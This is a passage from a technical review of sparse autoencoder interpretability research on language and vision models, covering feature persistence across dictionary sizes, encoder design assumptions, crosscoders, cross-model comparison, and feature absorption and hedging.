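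The unmatched 30% don't refute the recovery principle, because it doesn't predict that every latent will persist. Some went unmatched because of the random seed rather than the change in size. At 4,096 latents, 13% of the Gemini latents had no match in another SAE of the same size, compared with 27% that failed to persist. At 32,768, the figures were 45.5% and 51.5%, so most of the latents that failed to persist might have gone unmatched without any change in size. Other unmatched latents may be compounds that larger dictionaries break up, or children that still fire on the same inputs but whose directions have shifted.

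At dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a persistent latent was more common than a non-persistent one in 80 to 92% of random pairs, as the principle predicts. But common latents have more influence on the training loss, so this pattern would be unsurprising even without atomic features.

The first prediction is also hard to falsify, because the theorem's constant is unknown and so "many" has no numerical value. A result of 40% would have fitted as well as 70%. Simulations give a rough idea of what to expect when atomic features do exist. On artificial data with 4,096 features, 8 active at a time and k set correctly, 94 to 96% of latents persisted by firing pattern, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The share is much lower in the embedding models, either because they depart from the theory or because their features are harder to learn.

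Nor does persistence show that a latent is atomic, since SAEs of every size may learn the same compound.

### Changing the training data

If features are properties of the model, an SAE should find them regardless of the text it is trained on. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) treats reliance on an external dataset as a flaw and aims to remove that reliance.

Under the recovery principle, the training text only determines which features are common enough to recover, and doesn't change the features themselves. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet fit the first part of this claim. They almost always had latents for chemical elements that appeared often in text like their training data, and usually lacked latents for the rarest ones.

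Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of their datasets. One mixture contained all the datasets, one only those built from Wikipedia, and one only the rest. The other two came from a random division of the datasets. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions had a match in the SAE trained on another mixture. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Latents that were common in both mixtures were much more likely to match.

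The comparison shows that the mixtures are not so alike that any method would find the same directions in them. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, since components with similar variances can rotate freely when the data change slightly. Some pairs of mixtures also share data. For example, the Wikipedia mixture and one of the random halves both contain FEVER, Natural Questions and a set of 10 million question-answer pairs.

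Peng and colleagues did not report how well two SAEs of this size agree when only the seed changes, which would give an upper reference point for the matches. For Gemini, that agreement was 87% at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768, so seed differences could account for a substantial part of the disagreement between mixtures. The experiment supports a shared core of features, but it doesn't measure how much of the rest depends on the data.

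### Parent features that disappear and return

The third prediction conflicts most directly with the usual account of splitting. Peng and colleagues explain it with a "molecular" model, in which small dictionaries learn mixtures of atomic features and larger ones separate them. Suppose a text about a cat has the embedding pet + cat and a text about a dog has pet + dog, where pet, cat and dog are perpendicular unit vectors. The best dictionary depends on how many latents it has available for these texts.

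| Latents for the family | Directions, before scaling | Active per text | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | 0 |
| Three | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 |

When the SAE has one latent, that latent fires on all pets. With two latents, neither fires on all pets, so the parent latent appears to have split. With three, a latent that fires on all pets can reappear.

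The table also shows why adding latents may not be enough to split the compounds. The two compounds already reconstruct both texts exactly with one active latent, so a third latent would improve neither reconstruction nor sparsity. Separate latents do reduce the error when the strengths of pet and cat vary independently. For a text with the embedding pet + 0.5 cat, the compound leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate latents leave none. But this requires two active latents, so if k is too low, the compounds may remain however large the dictionary becomes.

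Peng and colleagues looked for this pattern in real SAEs using three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that identified it best on half the data, then calculated F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies, so the gains at narrow levels did not come with losses at broad ones.

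Words beginning with "a" show the disappearance and return clearly. The next table gives the share of words in each of four groups that activated the best "a" latent in the Gemini SAE.

| Latents | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents had taken over most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions were mixtures, as the model predicts. The "ab" latent's direction, for example, was about 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. At 131,072 latents, the SAE had both a general "a" latent and latents for the individual pairs.

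However, the largest SAE also had a k of 128, four times that of the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same k, the loss of parents at middle sizes disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This control used SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, so it did not test the size where the table shows the drop.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, supports the emphasis on k. In artificial data with correlated features, their SAEs mixed part of one feature into the latents for others. This mixing disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. But a higher k isn't always better. Raising k from 32 to 128 in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents reduced the share of persistent latents from 73% to 59%.

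The molecular model could also explain why related latents often have similar directions. In Anthropic's SAE, the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. If each direction is a mixture that includes "San Francisco", the directions will be similar, and separating out the shared part should move them apart. Among the Gemini latents for "a" prefixes, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. But k also doubled between those two SAEs, so dictionary size may not be the only cause.

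Peng and colleagues treat the directions of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atomic features. This is reasonable for illustrating the model, but it assumes those latents don't divide further.

### How far the two accounts conflict

The two groups studied different models and asked nearly opposite questions.

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Residual streams of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B | Outputs of two embedding models |
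| Average active latents | 35 to 44 | 32 to 128, rising with size |
| Question | Do a larger SAE's latents have counterparts in a smaller one? | Do a smaller SAE's latents have matches in every larger one? |

The recovery principle implies that a larger dictionary will contain features the smaller one lacks, and stitching experiments turned up such features, so the two largely agree on completeness. The counts from Leask and colleagues are also compatible with the principle. Their smallest SAE had 768 latents. The next had 1,536, of which 657 were novel and 879 had counterparts in the smallest. At least 111 of those 879 must therefore have shared a counterpart with another latent, so some splitting or recombination must have accompanied the new information.

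As dictionaries keep growing, Leask and colleagues expect more compounds, while Peng and colleagues expect compounds to break up if k is high enough. The GPT-2 series can't settle this disagreement, because its dictionaries grew 128-fold while L0 rose only from 35 to 44. Even if Peng and colleagues are right, compounds should survive under those conditions. Repeating the series with a higher L0 for the larger SAEs would test the disagreement directly.

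The evidence for recovery also comes only from embedding models. An embedding is a final output that no later layer uses, unlike the activations inside a generative model, so these experiments can't show whether the recovered features play any part in a model's computation. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

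## Agreement between autoencoder designs and between models

The comparisons so far mostly varied the seed, the dictionary size or the training text while keeping the same SAE design and model. If features are canonical, different designs should also find the same ones in the same activations. Whether different models contain the same features is a separate question, because two models could each have a different canonical set, or they could share features that one SAE design finds and another misses.

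### What each encoder can detect

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design makes an assumption about how concepts are arranged in the activations. The encoder computes pre-activations p, and its nonlinear function then picks the nearest point in some set S of permitted codes:

σ(p) = the z in S that minimises ‖z − p‖².

ReLU and TopK encoders each project their pre-activations onto a set of codes, S. For ReLU, S contains every code without negative entries. For TopK, S contains only those with at most k nonzero entries, so the projection keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU adds an on-off switch to ReLU, and the switch is a projection onto codes of zeros and ones.

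An autoencoder's design determines the shape of the region in which a latent fires. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a fixed value, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. With TopK, only the ranking of the pre-activations matters. If there are no biases, doubling an activation doubles every pre-activation and keeps their order, so the region depends only on the activation's direction. Using TopK also means assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents.

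### Two hard cases

Suppose three concepts produce activations near 1, 2 and 3 along a line. Any flat boundary that puts 2 on the active side also puts 1 or 3 there, so no ReLU latent can fire for the middle concept alone. Hindupur and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement with two-dimensional clusters at different distances from the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest. For a cluster that no straight line could separate, F1 never exceeded 0.5. A latent would get that score if it fired on three equally common clusters when only one was correct. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters.

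The other hard case is concepts that differ in dimension. The test data had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters. TopK used k latents for every cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. A k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster is therefore far too large for the 6-dimensional one. BatchTopK should have less of this problem because it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs.

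Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both cases. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and the code depends on the squared distances dᵢ = ‖h − wᵢ‖²:

z = sparsemax(−λd).

Sparsemax returns the code nearest to its input whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. λ controls how quickly a latent's value falls with distance. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, an activation at 2 gives −d = (−1, 0, −1) and the code (0, 1, 0), so only the middle latent now fires. An activation at 1.5 gives the code (0.5, 0.5, 0).

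| Design | Concepts that no flat boundary separates | Concepts of different dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | fails | adapts |
| JumpReLU | fails | adapts |
| TopK | partial success | fails |
| SpaDE | succeeds | adapts |

SpaDE also did best on activations from trained networks. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did not. SpaDE's best latents were also the most specific to single image classes in the vision model DINOv2.

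These results explain how designs can disagree, but not how much they do on a language model. The tests measure how well each design isolates labelled concepts, not how many latents two designs share. The concepts are also mutually exclusive, whereas a language model's activation usually combines many features. SpaDE was designed to handle the two hard cases, so its success on them is unsurprising, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim it is the best design in general.

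Other assumptions can have similar effects. *AbsTopK* points out that the usual designs use nonnegative codes, so a single latent can't represent both ends of a two-sided feature.

Two designs can also disagree without either being wrong. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), ordinary SAEs treat concepts as directions and reconstruct an activation as a nonnegative sum of a few directions. Other methods treat concepts as points and reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of a few such points, called landmarks. If a concept forms a curve, an ordinary SAE can cover it with a small group of directions that span it, while the other methods can cover it with landmarks along it.

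### Models without shared coordinates

Because the residual stream has no privileged basis, the fifth entry of one model's activation has no particular relation to the fifth entry of another's. Cosine similarity between latents from two models is therefore meaningless until researchers align the models' coordinates.

One way to compare latents between two models is to run both models on the same text and correlate their latents' activations. Two latents that always fire on the same tokens with proportional strengths have a correlation of 1, whatever their directions.

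Another is to learn a rotation. Let A and B contain the centred activations of two models of the same width, with one row per token. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix R that minimises

‖BR − A‖²,

where R must preserve lengths and angles. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied this to nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one model and applied directly to another reconstructed most internal layers worse than the mean activation would have. After the rotation, it explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

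McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in rotated coordinates. However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that they share features, because an SAE can also reconstruct data that contain no features if their covariance matches that of the activations. In a smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, SAEs explained 94 to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations.

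Comparing firing patterns is a stricter test. McCann ran the same SAE on two models' activations and correlated each latent's values on one model with its values on the other across tokens. Before the rotation, the average correlation was at most 0.08. Afterwards, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15 to 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation aligned a substantial part, but far from all, of what the latents detect.

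### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary for several models, or for several layers of one model. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. For a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat, the reconstructions are

ĥ_base = Σ zᵢ dᵢ_base + c_base
ĥ_chat = Σ zᵢ dᵢ_chat + c_chat.

The encoder takes both models' activations as input and computes a single value zᵢ for each latent, while the decoder has a separate direction for that latent in each model. The two directions don't need to be similar or even have the same number of entries.

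*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) learns one set of latents for several models. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes only its activation, and reconstructs the activations of all the models from that code. *SPARC* also learns a shared set of latents, and it forces the same latents to be active in each model.

These methods reward agreement, so they may create some of it. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that they align only the numbering of the latents, because each model still has its own encoder and decoder. If dogs and leashes usually appear together, the same latent could have a "dog" direction in one model and a "leash" direction in another.

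*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* checks whether the shared features also appear in SAEs trained on each model separately. For the vision model ViT, 38% of the joint dictionary's directions had a counterpart in the separate SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. The figures were 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. All three were much higher than a baseline of random directions, but most of the joint dictionary had no close counterpart. Joint training may have changed the features, or the separate SAEs may have missed them. Even two separate SAEs of the same model share only some of their latents, so comparing such a pair at the same threshold would help distinguish these explanations.

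A more direct check uses artificial data in which the shared features are known. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied models that embed images and text in one space. They gave a matching pursuit SAE a small extra penalty that encourages an image and its caption to have similar codes, and tested it on artificial data with two types of shared concept.

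| Artificial data | Ordinary SAE, matching accuracy | SAE with penalty, matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts have the same direction for images and text | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Shared concepts have different directions | about 0.82 | about 0.82 |

The penalty helped when the concepts had a common direction and otherwise did no harm. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that it doesn't create shared features that aren't in the data. That holds for the small weight they used, but a stronger penalty could have a different effect. The data also contained some shared concepts in both cases, so the test doesn't show what happens when there are none.

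### Latents that seem to belong to one model

Joint dictionaries can also exaggerate differences. If a crosscoder latent's base direction has a length close to zero, researchers usually conclude that fine-tuning created the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways in which this conclusion can be wrong. Both come from the L1 penalty in the original crosscoder,

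λ Σ zᵢ(‖dᵢ_base‖ + ‖dᵢ_chat‖).

The first is shrinkage, which removes weak contributions entirely, as in an ordinary SAE. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.04 in the base model appears only in the chat model's reconstruction, so it looks absent from the base model when it is only weak there.

The second, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, can occur even if the two models are identical. Suppose both represent a feature along a unit vector a. One latent with directions (a, a) has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two latents with directions (a, 0) and (0, a) also have a total penalty of 2λ, so the loss is the same, but this solution seems to contain one feature unique to each model. BatchTopK favours the single shared latent because it counts active latents.

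To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues test whether a supposedly chat-only latent helps explain the base model's activations. They find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β zᵢ dᵢ_chat − h_base‖²

over many tokens and divide it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They then repeat the calculation separately for the crosscoder's reconstructions and for its errors. A high ratio in the reconstructions suggests decoupling, because other latents have captured the feature. A high ratio in the errors suggests shrinkage.

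An L1 crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with an L0 of 100, had 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only, but most failed the test. Most of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the same layer with the same L0 passed. The L1 penalty made important latents more reproducible across seeds in Delisle and Tan's experiments, but it can also create false differences between models.

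Minder and colleagues supported this result with an intervention. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the modified activations through the chat model's later layers. They used the lengths of each latent's two directions to select the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific, then split these into a more specific and a less specific half. Near the start of a response, adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap in KL divergence between the two models, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents with the larger effect.

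The BatchTopK latents included ones for refusals, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. But the crosscoder missed a lot. Over full responses, adding all its latents closed 59% of the gap, and substituting the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

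### Following features through training

The same methods can compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint are hard to use for this because a latent in one SAE may have no match in another for reasons unrelated to how the model changed, such as the SAE's random seed.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints. One latent shared by the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens fired on the word ending "-ists". Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually raised its loss by less than 0.2. Checkpoints far apart in training were harder to describe with one dictionary, with a loss increase of about 0.35 and more dead latents.

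He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints. They decomposed weights instead of activations, specifically the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Each token has one row in this matrix and one code shared by all the checkpoints, while each latent has a separate direction at each checkpoint. A latent is active for a token when its value in the token's code, multiplied by the length of its direction, exceeds a threshold. For example, if the value is 2 and the threshold is 1, the latent is inactive at a checkpoint where its direction has length 0.3 and active where the length is 0.8. A latent can therefore emerge or fade during training while keeping the same index in the dictionary.

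These dictionaries explained 81 to 92% of the variance in three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. The Pythia-160M dictionary reconstructed checkpoints left out of its training almost as well as those included. In Pythia, the latents changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Linear classifiers applied directly to the rows began to detect word categories, such as nouns for animals, in the same period. The classifiers don't use the dictionary, so its design can't have produced their result.

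### Shared text and shared starting points

Two models can have matching latents just because they receive the same text. Heap and colleagues found single-token latents even in networks with random weights, and such latents could have near-perfect counterparts in any network that receives the same tokens. Untrained models are therefore a useful control, and only agreement beyond that found with untrained models is evidence that two trained models learned the same feature.

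Matching firing patterns also don't show that both models use a feature, but interventions can test this. McCann took steering vectors for properties such as sentiment from one Pythia model and added them to other Pythia models without rotating them. The vectors changed those models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's, which suggests disruption more than shared meaning. A rotated vector that had the same specific effect in both models would be much better evidence of a shared feature.

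False agreement between SAEs may also come from their starting weights. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues matched Gemma Scope latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose warn that this result probably depended on the suite's SAEs sharing a random seed. The same caution applies to any comparison between layers or models that uses these SAEs.

Shared starting weights may also explain a puzzling result in McCann's experiments. SAEs trained separately on different Pythia models had decoder directions with an average best-match similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers without any rotation, even though the models' coordinates appeared to differ by a random rotation. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a similarity below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and barely moved,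 which is plausible because McCann used only 65,536 tokens. Repeating the comparison with a different seed for each SAE would test this explanation.

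## Whether a learned feature can be divided further

SAEs can agree on the same compound latent, so showing that a latent is atomic requires a separate test. Any direction can be written as a sum of other directions in infinitely many ways, so a division is informative only if the parts can occur or be used separately. One part might occur in the data without the other, or later layers of the model might use one part without the other. The second is stronger evidence, but it requires changing one part and observing what the model does.

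### Why sparsity favours compounds

The coloured shapes from the first section pass both tests if a model answers questions about colour and shape separately. Suppose the model represents three colours and three shapes as perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that a blue square has the activation blue + square. A dictionary of combinations represents the blue square with a single latent, which has the direction (blue + square)/√2 and the value √2.

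| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of latent values | 2 | 1.41 |
| Highest cosine similarity between two latents | 0 | 0.5 |

Using one latent for each of the nine combinations is sparser on both measures, however often each combination occurs. "Blue square" therefore gets its own latent even if colour and shape are statistically independent, provided that their strengths keep a fixed ratio.

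If objects have three attributes with ten possible values each, an SAE with 30 latents would use three per object, while one with 1,000 latents would use only one. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything about how the model represents them.

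The last row of the table suggests a way to detect compounds. *Tree SAE* (2026) finds each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and averages the results, treating a high average as a sign of composition. But a model might place two atomic features close together, which would also raise the average.

### SAEs trained on a dictionary

Leask and colleagues looked for compounds by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

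The latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system divided into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test such decompositions more widely, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so one relevant description, such as "science", would often have been enough to identify the right one.

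The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction worsened only slightly. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are often compositions of latents from smaller ones.

The decompositions are unlikely to be accidental, because four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of the variance in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But the decompositions are far from complete. Explaining 55% of the variance corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.74 between a direction and its reconstruction. The parts listed for Einstein would also fit other famous German physicists, so whatever distinguishes him may be in the unexplained variance.

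The match with smaller SAEs also doesn't show which latents are simple. Suppose a model has two perpendicular atomic features, a and b, that never occur together. A small SAE with one latent for both might learn s = (a + b)/√2. A larger SAE could learn a and b separately, and each would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with s. A meta-SAE could then describe a as s plus a remainder, although a is atomic and s is the mixture.

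Showing that the model treats the "Einstein" latent as composite would require an intervention. Researchers could remove the "German" part of the latent's contribution and check whether the model gets worse at stating Einstein's nationality but not his profession. Leask and colleagues compared directions and descriptions, which can't show whether the model treats the latent as composite.

### Feature absorption

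A spelling experiment provides this kind of evidence for one latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B examples of words followed by their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe to read each letter from the activations and looked for SAE latents that did the same.

Many SAEs had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" or "starts with L" but did not activate on some apparently arbitrary words starting with that letter. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives the example of a "starts with L" latent that does not activate on "lion", where a more specific latent represents both the lion and the initial L. This absorption differs from harmless splitting, in which an "L" latent divides into one for capitals and one for lower case, because those two latents together still cover the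 words starting with L.

In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, the "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the probe's direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from this latent, setting the rest to zero had little effect. The model was using the spelling part of the "short" latent separately from the rest, so the latent is not atomic.

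Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a is the direction for "starts with L" and b is the direction for "lion". The activation is a + b for "lion" and a for other L words. In the proof, a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The encoder vectors are a − δb and b, and the corresponding decoder directions are a and b + δa.

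| Word | Latent values, δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another L word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "lion" | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

Reconstruction is exact in every column. If 20% of inputs contain only the parent and 5% contain both, the average sum of the values is

0.05(2 − δ) + 0.20,

which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof lets the second decoder direction grow longer. With its length fixed at 1, the "lion" latent would have a value of 1.41 under full absorption, and the average would still fall to about 0.27.

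SAEs trained on artificial data with these frequencies learned the absorbed solution. When the same features occurred independently, the SAEs recovered all of them. TopK-style SAEs also absorb features, even without a penalty on latent values, because merging two latents frees one to represent something else.

If the parent's strength varies, the parent latent fires weakly as a correction. In one simulation, the latent's value was 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and it did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A milder form of absorption appeared even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

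### Measuring absorption

The original absorption rate has four steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one and add another if it raises the F1 of a classifier by more than 0.03, so that ordinary splitting doesn't count as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. Measure how each remaining latent affects the model's answer. Count the word as absorbed if the most influential latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next by at least 1.0 in its effect on the letter's score.
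4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their metric probably underestimates the rate, because it misses words where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already copied the spelling information to another token.

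Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure to partial absorption, several absorbing latents and all layers. Instead of testing a latent's effect on the output, such versions can measure how much of the probe's direction it supplies. If p is the probe's direction, latent i supplies the share

zᵢ(dᵢ · p) / (h · p).

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar measure to families of concepts as well as to first letters. Relying on the probe makes the test faster and more general, but the test no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed part.

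### When one direction replaces a family

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term absorption, but for something different, and derives a formula for it. Here, one parent direction, such as "fruit", replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Each child has the direction v + αr, where v is the shared parent direction, r is specific to the child and α is the size of the specific part. Suppose k children are active and each active latent adds a penalty of λ.

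- Using k child latents gives no error and costs λk.
- Using only the parent latent leaves an error of α²k and costs λ, for a total of α²k + λ.

The parent alone is cheaper when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1).

With α² = 0.25 and three active children, the boundary is λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the children give a lower loss than the parent (0.9 versus 1.05). At λ = 0.5, the parent gives a lower loss than the children (1.25 versus 1.5).

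The child latents here already contain the parent's direction, and no parent latent fires alongside them. This is close to what Chanin and colleagues call full absorption. Zhang and colleagues, however, count it as unabsorbed, and they acknowledge that their theorem does not predict the first-letter results.

The formula matched all 30 artificial settings to within 15%, but this check compared the same two strategies as the formula, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they came close to the predicted crossover in 12 of 16 settings.

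The evidence from Pythia-160M is mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's estimated boundary and its absorption. They found +0.41, which they attribute partly to the effect of family size on their measure. They then developed another measure, which compares how well the dictionary matches the parent and child directions, and fixed it before testing new families. The correlation was now −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce it. However, the parent direction was estimated differently at each layer. Adding the parent direction to the activations also shifted the model's output as much as adding a child direction, so the intervention can't show that the model treats them as separate features. The results support a link between semantic families and dictionary structure,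 but they don't identify latents that can't be divided further.

### Too few or too many active latents

Features can also mix without a hierarchy if too few latents are allowed to fire. *Sparse but Wrong* proves this for two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, in an SAE that can use only one latent per input. Suppose f1 occurs alone on 20% of inputs and both occur together on 10%, always with strength 1. A correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the first latent to 0.97f1 + 0.24f2 adds an error of 0.06 when f1 is alone but reduces the error from 1 to 0.53 when both are present. The average falls to about 0.065, so training moves away from the correct dictionary.

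In a simulation with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. An SAE restricted to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction. A plot of error against L0 would therefore make the wrong dictionary look better. Every latent in the low-L0 SAE mixed true features together. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned some mixtures, but many latents remained correct.

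Correlated features mix into each other's latents with the same sign as their correlation. A latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature, and steering with it would push the model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept. The proof requires only that the features sometimes occur together, so independent features could mix too, although uncorrelated ones stayed separate in a small simulation.

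To find a suitable L0 without knowing the features, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes training SAEs at several values and comparing

c_dec = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents.

Two mixed latents overlap if they share a component, so c_dec should be lowest when the latents are purest. For the coloured shapes, c_dec is 0 for the six simple latents and 0.25 for the nine combinations. In the 50-feature simulation, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the minimum stayed roughly there when the features were placed in 40 dimensions, where they overlapped.

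On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 datasets, small sets of latents were also best at identifying known concepts when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would make them too sparse. But in one Gemma layer, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out low L0 values than for choosing an exact one.

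Chanin and colleagues found a different optimal L0 for first-letter latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Single-latent F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, and the best L0 also varied by letter. These are different SAEs and a narrower task, but the conflict makes it doubtful that one L0 is correct for all features. *Sparse but Wrong* itself suggests that an L0 of 750 may be too high for some latents and too low for others.

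The L0 at which training starts also matters. In the simulation, an SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many of its mixtures.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Tying each encoder vector to its decoder direction should prevent absorption, which occurs only when the two differ. According to *Broken Latents*, this seemed to work in toy models, but tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B still showed similar effects. One possible reason is that a real SAE has fewer latents than the model has features.

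Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, isolate this cause with an SAE that has one latent for two features. One feature, the parent, is active on 25% of inputs, and the other, the child, is active with it on a fifth of those. If the latent represents only the parent, the average squared error is 0.050. Adding 0.24 of the child's direction for each unit of the parent's lowers the error to about 0.038, and the trained latent contained close to that amount of the child's direction. They call this feature hedging, because the latent covers part of a second feature instead of representing one properly.

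| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Fewer than the features |
| Relation between features | Hierarchy, or nearly so | Any correlation |
| Encoder and decoder | Change in different ways | Change in the same way |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

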